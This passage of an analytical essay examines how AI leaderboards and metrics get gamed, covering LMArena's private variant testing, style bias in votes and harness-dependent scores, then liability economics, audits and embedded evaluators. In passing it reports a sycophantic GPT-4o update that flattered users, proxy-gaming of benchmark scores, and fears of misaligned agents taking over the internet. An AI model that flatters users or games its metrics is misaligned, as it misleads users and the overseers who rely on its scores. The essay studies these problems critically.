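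The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains from testing multiple variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena points out that these figures depend on the spread of the simulated scores, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

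LMArena is right that the noise shrinks as votes accumulate. If the site adds 10,000 new votes to the 1,200 behind the 20-point overstatement, only about 2 points of it remain, but by then the launch publicity is over.

Some of the gain can also be real. If the variants' true ratings vary as much as the measurement errors do, the winner will appear about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will last, as in the earlier selection example. LMArena considers this a benefit because testing helps developers find their best model, but it benefits users only if voters reward the qualities users need.

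Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than expected. Their stake in the rankings is a reason to check the disputed estimates, but LMArena confirms that it let developers privately test several variants.

### Unequal access to prompts

Each contest also shows the developer what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that the paper undercounts open models and put their share at 40.9%. But the paper's two categories add up to 38.6%, so the dispute seems to be mostly about which models count as open.

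To test whether the data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of Arena data. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. The last column gives the three copies' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
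|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers read this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model improves on the test without improving more generally. LMArena replies that no person voted in the experiment, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on the real leaderboard. The flat MMLU score also doesn't show that the gain was worthless, since a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect better conversation. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help a model with Arena-like prompts. In the sample of Arena prompts that Cohere received, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

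### Votes for length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard, measured how much presentation affects votes (LMSYS, 2024). It added each answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and list items to the rating formula, then estimated how much each feature sways voters and removed that effect from the ratings.

For example, suppose two models give equally useful information, but voters choose the one with longer answers 57% of the time. The ordinary method rates that model about 49 points higher. If length explains the whole preference, correcting for it makes the ratings equal.

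After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two smaller models, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. The new order fits the experience of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as reported by The Decoder. He found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower on the site, and noticed small models near the top that seemed to know little about the world.

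LMArena later added emojis and emotional tone to the correction. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) cautions that the analysis is observational, so cheerful answers may be better for reasons other than their tone. Similarly, if an answer is longer because it includes a useful worked example, correcting for length can take away credit it deserved.

No correction of this kind checks whether an answer is true, so voters can still approve persuasive errors, as Wen and colleagues' checkers did.

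### The leaderboard's rules and customers in 2026

The operators have adopted several of the changes that Singh and colleagues asked for. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 the site began giving less weight to contests involving models that appear often. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The site still showed highly rated models more often than others that month, but under its October 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments. The site also keeps a public list of retired models.

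Another rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

But developers can still test several variants privately, see the results and withdraw the variants they don't want. Arena also gives them conversation data from those tests. Arena has not adopted the paper's main recommendation, which was to publish every score permanently.

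Arena has also added rankings that don't depend on votes, but these have had proxy problems too. Its ranking of AI agents included a "steerability" score for how well a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Models earned credit only for these corrections, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it than one that got things right the first time. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026.

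The company now earns money from the developers it ranks. LMArena (2026) says it sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI use them to improve their models. Constantin (2026) reports that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million by June. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026)).

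Arena has a reason to keep large developers happy, but that doesn't show that a customer has bought a better rank. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the private tests, whose results go only to the developer.

### What it costs to get a score

Arena's visitors use the models for free, so they have no reason to prefer a cheaper one. Most benchmarks also ignore cost. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, cost is an attribute the proxy omits, so a developer can let it rise as long as the score rises too.

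Suppose a coding agent solves 40% of tasks in one attempt and can tell when it has failed. With up to five independent attempts, it will solve 92% of tasks at 2.3 times the average cost per task. On a leaderboard that doesn't show cost, the same model would appear more than twice as capable.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared elaborate coding agents with simple methods, such as retrying when the code failed a test, and found that the simple methods did about as well. Agents with similar accuracy differed in cost by a factor of almost 100. The models it tested are now old, but a benchmark score alone still doesn't show how much it cost to achieve. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, November 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year, but that much of the progress at the frontier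 had come from using more expensive models.

Buyers need to know a model's price as well as its score. If one model resolves 90% of customer requests at $2 per request and another resolves 88% at 5 cents, a firm with 100,000 requests would pay $195,000 more for the higher-ranked model. That model would resolve 2,000 more requests, at $97.50 for each additional one. That might be reasonable for legal claims but not for lost passwords.

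The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on puzzles most people can solve, publishes the cost per task beside each score. On its oldest test, ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task. Readers can see whether a developer improved the model or spent more on each answer, although the price a developer charges may not cover its costs.

### One model, two scores on the same day

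A score also depends on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers and that carries out its actions. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that the model has to work out for itself.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every developer | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's context-management features | 99.9% |

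OpenAI said Astra had "saturated" the test, meaning it had almost no room left to improve. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models.

Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things. The standard harness keeps the surrounding software the same, so a difference in score is more likely to come from the model. However, its scores may understate the performance a customer gets if the product includes OpenAI's features. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would attribute the effect of the software to the model.

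### What rankings do well and whom they mislead

Blind votes have advantages over a developer's own claims. Voters who don't know the models' names can't favour a famous company, and they ask new questions for which no developer has an answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the operators' own study of the first 240,000 votes, found good agreement between the crowd and expert raters. The site also ranked the downloadable version of Maverick within about a week of its launch, which corrected the impression Meta had given faster than most academic reviews could have.

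A large gap between two models on the same harness is useful evidence, especially for general conversation, but a gap of a few points at launch is not. A hospital choosing software to summarise patient records should care more about omissions than about which answer a leaderboard visitor liked. It would do better to test five models on a hundred of its own records than to rely on leaderboard rank.

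A buyer that relies on a misleading rank pays for a model that performs badly, and its customers or patients may also be harmed. Smaller developers that publish only one result lose attention to a competitor that can choose from 27. A university team that copies the methods behind a top-ranked model may spend months reproducing a preference for long answers. The visitors who vote are unpaid, and under the current rules some of their work still helps companies improve unreleased models.

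## What changes when the choosers of a metric do not bear its costs

A hospital that chooses software by leaderboard rank may end up with bad summaries of its patients' records. Neither the developer that optimized for the rank nor Arena will have to treat those patients. In most of the earlier cases, too, much of the harm fell on people who had no say in the metric. Economists have long argued that people take too little care when others bear the harm from their mistakes, and the argument extends to choosing metrics. But developers may also choose bad metrics because they don't know what effects those metrics will have.

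### The developer's share of the harm

Suppose a developer can judge its system by a cheap metric or a careful one. The cheap metric saves the developer an amount m, which includes any additional revenue, and causes extra harm H. If the developer bears a share s of that harm, it prefers the cheap metric whenever

m > sH.

The cheap metric is worthwhile for society as a whole only if the developer's gain, m, exceeds the total harm, H. If m is $1 million and H is $5 million, the metric causes a net loss of $4 million, but a developer that bears less than 20% of the harm will still choose it. A developer with a 10% share gains $1 million and bears $500,000 of the harm, and other people bear the remaining $4.5 million.

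A harmful metric doesn't prove that s is low, because if H were only $600,000, a developer that bore all of it would still choose the cheap metric. The model also assumes that the developer knows both amounts, but under the rival explanation the developer doesn't.

### Four kinds of distance

Some harm falls on people who are not the developer's customers. Elaine Herzberg had no contract with Uber. If a husband never apologises because ChatGPT took his side, the harm falls on his wife, who may not use ChatGPT. Making the developer pay these people would raise s directly.

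Other harm comes later. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats $5 million of harm ten years away as about $1.9 million. If it bears half of that, it will choose the cheap metric, which it would have rejected if the harm were immediate. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives the example of Wells Fargo, which measured long-term customer relationships by the number of products sold to each customer. Under intense pressure to sell, its staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. The sales figures rose first, and the damage to the bank's reputation followed.

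A metric can also harm another team in the same organisation. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, the reviewers had to do the extra work. Thomas and Uminsky describe a similar effect in England in the 2000s, when hospitals faced targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department. The cancellations hurt the hospital as a whole, but not a manager judged on emergency waits.

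Finally, some harm goes unmeasured. The Google methods for choosing a proxy can't account for lost sleep that no experiment recorded. Raising s doesn't solve this by itself, because a developer that counts H as zero will choose the cheap metric even if the developer would bear all of the harm.

### Strong rewards and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of how workers shift effort towards whatever their employer measures. It begins with the American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

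One of the paper's models concerns a builder. Suppose the builder will happily work ten hours on a kitchen without a bonus. The homeowner wants care, which no contract can measure, and speed, which is easy to measure. Let the value of the job be the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. With a fixed fee, the builder doesn't mind how the time is divided, so the homeowner can ask for five hours of each and get a value of 25. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the builder may work twelve hours but will spend them all on speed, so the value falls to zero.

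Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this situation has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. The proof assumes that the two kinds of effort are interchangeable to the builder, that the job is worthless without the unmeasured kind, and that the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus.

When the conditions are less extreme, some reward is usually worthwhile. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best reward rate on the measured task is

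reward = B₁ − B₂ × c,

where B₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and c is how much unmeasured work each measured hour displaces. Suppose an hour of test preparation is worth 10, an hour of teaching pupils to think is worth 8, and each hour of the former displaces half an hour of the latter. The best reward is then 6 instead of 10. If the displacement is hour for hour and teaching pupils to think is worth 12, the best reward is −2, so the school should discourage test preparation. And if the two tasks support each other, c is negative and the reward should exceed 10.

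The paper cites evidence from sales and fast food. Among electronics firms, how hard it was to measure individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents, who typically work for commission. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Both patterns fit the theory, but other explanations are possible.

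A language model in training also has many ways to raise its score, but the developer can't use the equivalent of a fixed wage, because a reward that never varies would teach the model nothing. The closest substitutes are stopping training early and penalising drift from the starting model, which both limit how strongly the measured task shapes the model.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer wants both tasks done and loses money when workers neglect one, so it has a reason to weaken the reward. A company has much less reason to do so when its users or neighbours suffer from the neglect. Their model explains how a strongly rewarded metric distorts work inside a company, but the cost-share model is needed to explain why a company might knowingly leave the distortion alone.

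As a remedy, the paper also suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to somebody else. An AI company could exempt the team that checks a model's behaviour from growth targets. That team would also need the authority to stop a launch. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though its Model Behavior team had doubts about it.

### Companies that cannot pay or will not be sued

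Liability law should raise s, since it makes whoever causes harm pay for it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that the injurer's assets limit this effect. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest.

In Shavell's model, care costs x and reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that does damage L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are less than L minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes less care.

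Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. The test is worth running because it prevents $2 million of expected damage. Whether a company runs the test depends on its assets and on the legal rule. Strict liability makes the company pay for any accident it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it skipped the test.

| Company's assets | Expected saving from the test, strict liability | Expected saving from the test, negligence |
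|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $0.6 million | $0.9 million |
| $40 million | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| $60 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |

Under both rules, the richest company runs the $1 million test and the poorest skips it. The middle one runs it only under negligence, where taking proper care removes its liability altogether rather than just making an accident less likely. But a court applying a negligence rule must decide what proper care is, which is difficult when engineers disagree about how to test a model.

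Shavell's companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), adds the chance that the injurer never faces a lawsuit. If victims sue and win in one case out of ten, even a rich company has an s of about 10%. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates this "disappearing defendant" problem from the inability to pay, which earlier work had treated alike. The distinction affects the remedy, because a court could offset a one-in-ten chance of being sued by awarding ten times the damage, but a larger award does nothing to a company that couldn't pay the original one.

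For a company as rich as Meta, the lack of lawsuits is usually a bigger gap in liability than inability to pay. Patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over had no way of knowing it, and a voter in Poland could hardly sue Facebook over a party's angrier posts. Inability to pay matters more for small developers and for the largest risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, would struggle to pay for that much damage.

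Regulation is also imperfect, because the regulator often knows less about the risk than the company does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) concludes that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care, and that using both is generally better.

### Whether developers knew

Developers can choose the same bad metric because they don't know its costs or because they bear only a small share of them, but we should expect different things to happen before and after the harm in each case.

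| | If developers did not know | If others bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings beforehand | Few, or none that reach the people deciding | Managers hear them and go ahead |
| Correction once the harm is known | Prompt, whoever was paying | Prompt only if the fix is cheap or the harm starts to cost the developer |
| Developers harmed by their own metric | Common | Rare |

Past warnings mostly support the explanation that the people choosing the metric did not bear its costs. Gretchen Krueger had tested OpenAI's technology for risks to vulnerable users years before the crises, and Facebook's own researchers had reported what its interactions score rewarded. But leaks and lawsuits reveal the warnings that proved right, while nobody publishes the many that companies rightly ignored. These cases therefore make managers look better informed than they probably were.

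The hospital algorithm looks more like a case of ignorance, since nobody seems to have connected the label with the well-known gap in medical spending. But people outside the company may know what the chooser doesn't. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, says most teachers could surely have foreseen the problems with judging them mainly by test scores. An education department that didn't know about these problems may not have asked teachers.

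The evidence from how quickly companies correct their metrics is mixed. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update within days, but it went back to a version that was also sycophantic because it wanted to keep that version's technical gains. Facebook weakened its model for demoting "bad for the world" posts when people opened the app less often. Both decisions fit the cost explanation, but Facebook's handling of the angry-face reaction doesn't. Facebook took more than two years to remove the reaction's extra weight, although doing so caused no measurable loss of activity, and a company protecting only its revenue would have removed it at once.

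Developers often harm themselves with the metrics they choose, which is evidence against the idea that they choose poor metrics because others bear the harm. Wells Fargo damaged its own reputation. The company that sold car-loan leads built models that barely worked near its cut-off and halted the project. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation about five months later. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, treats such failures as normal and notes that they hurt designers as well as the people being measured.

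Defenders of the cost explanation can reply that the individuals who chose the metric escaped the consequences even when the company suffered. Most leaders of Uber's self-driving unit, for example, kept their jobs in the months after the Tempe crash. The reply is fair for Uber, but somebody inside a company nearly always gains from a metric, so defenders could use the same reply to explain any outcome. They need evidence that the people who gained also chose the metric.

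### Ignorance that is cheaper than knowledge

The two explanations also overlap, because a developer decides how much to find out. Suppose the cheap metric saves $1 million, but has a one-in-ten chance of doing $5 million of harm and otherwise does none. A study would reveal whether it does the harm. The study is worth up to $400,000 to society, because one time in ten it prevents a net loss of $4 million. A developer that bears 30% of the harm would pay at most $50,000 for the study, because one time in ten it would avoid a net loss of only $500,000. A developer that bears less than 20% would keep the metric whatever the study found, so it has no reason to pay for the study.

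That developer could honestly say that it didn't know. A study that merely documents ignorance therefore can't rule out the cost explanation.

To separate the effect of what developers know about a metric's harm from the effect of what they pay for it, researchers would have to vary the two independently. A large company could randomly assign product teams to four groups. The first would get an estimate of the harm their metrics cause, the second would have their budgets charged for that harm, the third would get both, and the fourth neither. No experiment of this kind on AI metrics seems to have been published.

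The closest thing to a test of these explanations is the work of Obermeyer and colleagues with the algorithm's developer. After they told the developer about the bias, it confirmed the result and helped them find a label that removed most of the bias. This suggests that ignorance was to blame, but a forthcoming paper about racial bias would also have made doing nothing riskier for the developer, and a successful experiment doesn't show that the product changed. The evidence is enough to conclude that neither ignorance nor incentives explain the whole problem, but not to estimate how much of it each causes.

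### Making developers pay

Liability can change how much of a metric's costs its chooser bears. Meta's settlement with the states changed product design by limiting how long teenagers can use its apps by default, but it did not change the ranking metric. The effect of liability also depends on who is liable. The federal rule on clinical algorithms places the duty on hospitals, which leaves the developer's share of the costs largely unchanged.

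*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two ways lawmakers can deal with defendants too poor to pay for the harm they cause, which are to require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Few such companies would buy full insurance voluntarily. If a company with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly, but otherwise it weakens their incentive to be careful. A minimum asset requirement shuts out some small companies whose products would do more good than harm.

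An insurer that wanted to observe an AI company's precautions would need to measure something, such as the number of safety tests passed, and the company would then have a reason to improve that number. Courts can also lead developers to adopt defensive metrics, which protect them from blame without reducing harm. For example, a chatbot that tells every user to see a doctor is easy to defend in a lawsuit but not much use to someone with a cold.

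Liability can also discourage a company from measuring harm. Suppose victims of a $5 million harm would win 10% of the time without internal evidence and 60% of the time with it, and that a fix costs $1 million. A company that never investigates expects to pay $500,000. One that investigates and finds the harm must either spend $1 million on the fix or expect to pay $3 million. The incentive is realistic, because Florida's complaint against OpenAI uses the company's own explanation of the sycophantic update. Nobody appears to know how often companies respond by investigating less. Courts could reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as negligence, and legislators could require testing.

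### Independent audits

An audit addresses unmeasured harm by having an outsider check for it, so the developer can no longer avoid knowing about it. Illinois adopted independent audits in SB 315, an advanced AI law that the state's governor signed in July 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* counts it among the transparency bills that Anthropic supported before Amodei, its CEO, decided that transparency was no longer enough. He now wants mandatory outside testing and a government agency that can block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

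SB 315 is too new to judge by its results. The hospital study is still the best evidence that outside scrutiny can work, because it found a bias that the industry's own comparisons had missed. Few auditors get as much data as the study's researchers had. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* therefore calls for standards, funding and sufficient access for independent evaluators.

Auditors also have to choose metrics. An auditor who checked only whether the hospital algorithm forecast costs equally well for Black and white patients would have approved it. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that auditors must justify the metrics they use, even if they report every available fairness metric. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, an industry case study, points to a list of more than 20 fairness metrics and warns that Goodhart's law also applies to audit metrics.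 Manheim suggests keeping some metrics secret, or choosing them at random or afterwards, so that people can't prepare for them, but the people under review may find the process unfair.

A developer that picks and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The audit's scope may also be narrow. Amodei's proposed tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, so a model could pass all of them and still flatter people in ways that lead them to ruin their marriages.

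### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.

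With ordinary reports, the company decides what outsiders learn. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei admitting that in Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator inside OpenAI in April 2025 might have read the staff's doubts about the new GPT-4o alongside its excellent A/B results before the release.

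Anthropic committed to the plan immediately. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law and reports that Anthropic had begun working with them by November. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. It is too early to know whether the arrangement has changed any decision about a metric.

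Evaluators may do little to improve a company's metrics. They would check whether the company follows the practices it "claim[s] to be following", in Amodei's words as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, but a company can faithfully follow a bad metric. Evaluators who need the company's permission to stay also have a reason to be lenient, and the company's share of the harm stays the same unless a regulator, a court or the public acts on their reports.

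Amodei expects reputation to supply some of that pressure. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Thomas and Uminsky also mention that scandals made it harder for Facebook to hire engineers. But a recruit's stated reason is also a proxy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that applicants may praise a practice to show that they would fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of its importance.

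### Giving affected people a say

Thomas and Uminsky want developers to involve the people a system affects most, along with experts in the field, from the first stage of designing a metric. The people affected bear much of H and gain little of m, so they have no reason to accept a tradeoff that benefits only the developer. They may also know things that the developer doesn't, as the teachers did. Thomas and Uminsky cite Slee's argument that companies have the wrong incentives to set the rules their algorithms need, and that journalists without Facebook's financial interests would set better rules for its feed.

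They support the proposal with case studies but do not test it. One of their examples suggests what affected people could contribute. According to official figures, English emergency departments saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time. Patients can misremember a wait, but a gap of 21 points is a good reason to check the official count, though it doesn't show that patients would have designed a better target.

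The people affected may also want different things. In the fraud example, a cardholder wants the card to work at midnight, while a customer who has just lost $2,000 wants stricter checks. Manheim warns that a compromise that only hides such a conflict can produce an incoherent metric, which is often worse than doing nothing. He recommends structured discussion to settle the goals first. Some people can't take part because nobody knows in advance who they are. Uber could have consulted the residents of Tempe, but it couldn't have known which pedestrian its car would hit.

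Consultation also gives the affected people much less power than a veto would. If they could refuse the cheap metric, a developer that saved $1 million by using it could offer them $700,000 to accept $600,000 of harm, and both sides would gain. If the harm were $5 million, compensating them would cost more than the developer saved, so it would have to use the careful metric. No company can negotiate with millions of users one by one, so somebody has to represent them. A developer that appoints the representatives keeps much of its control over the choice.
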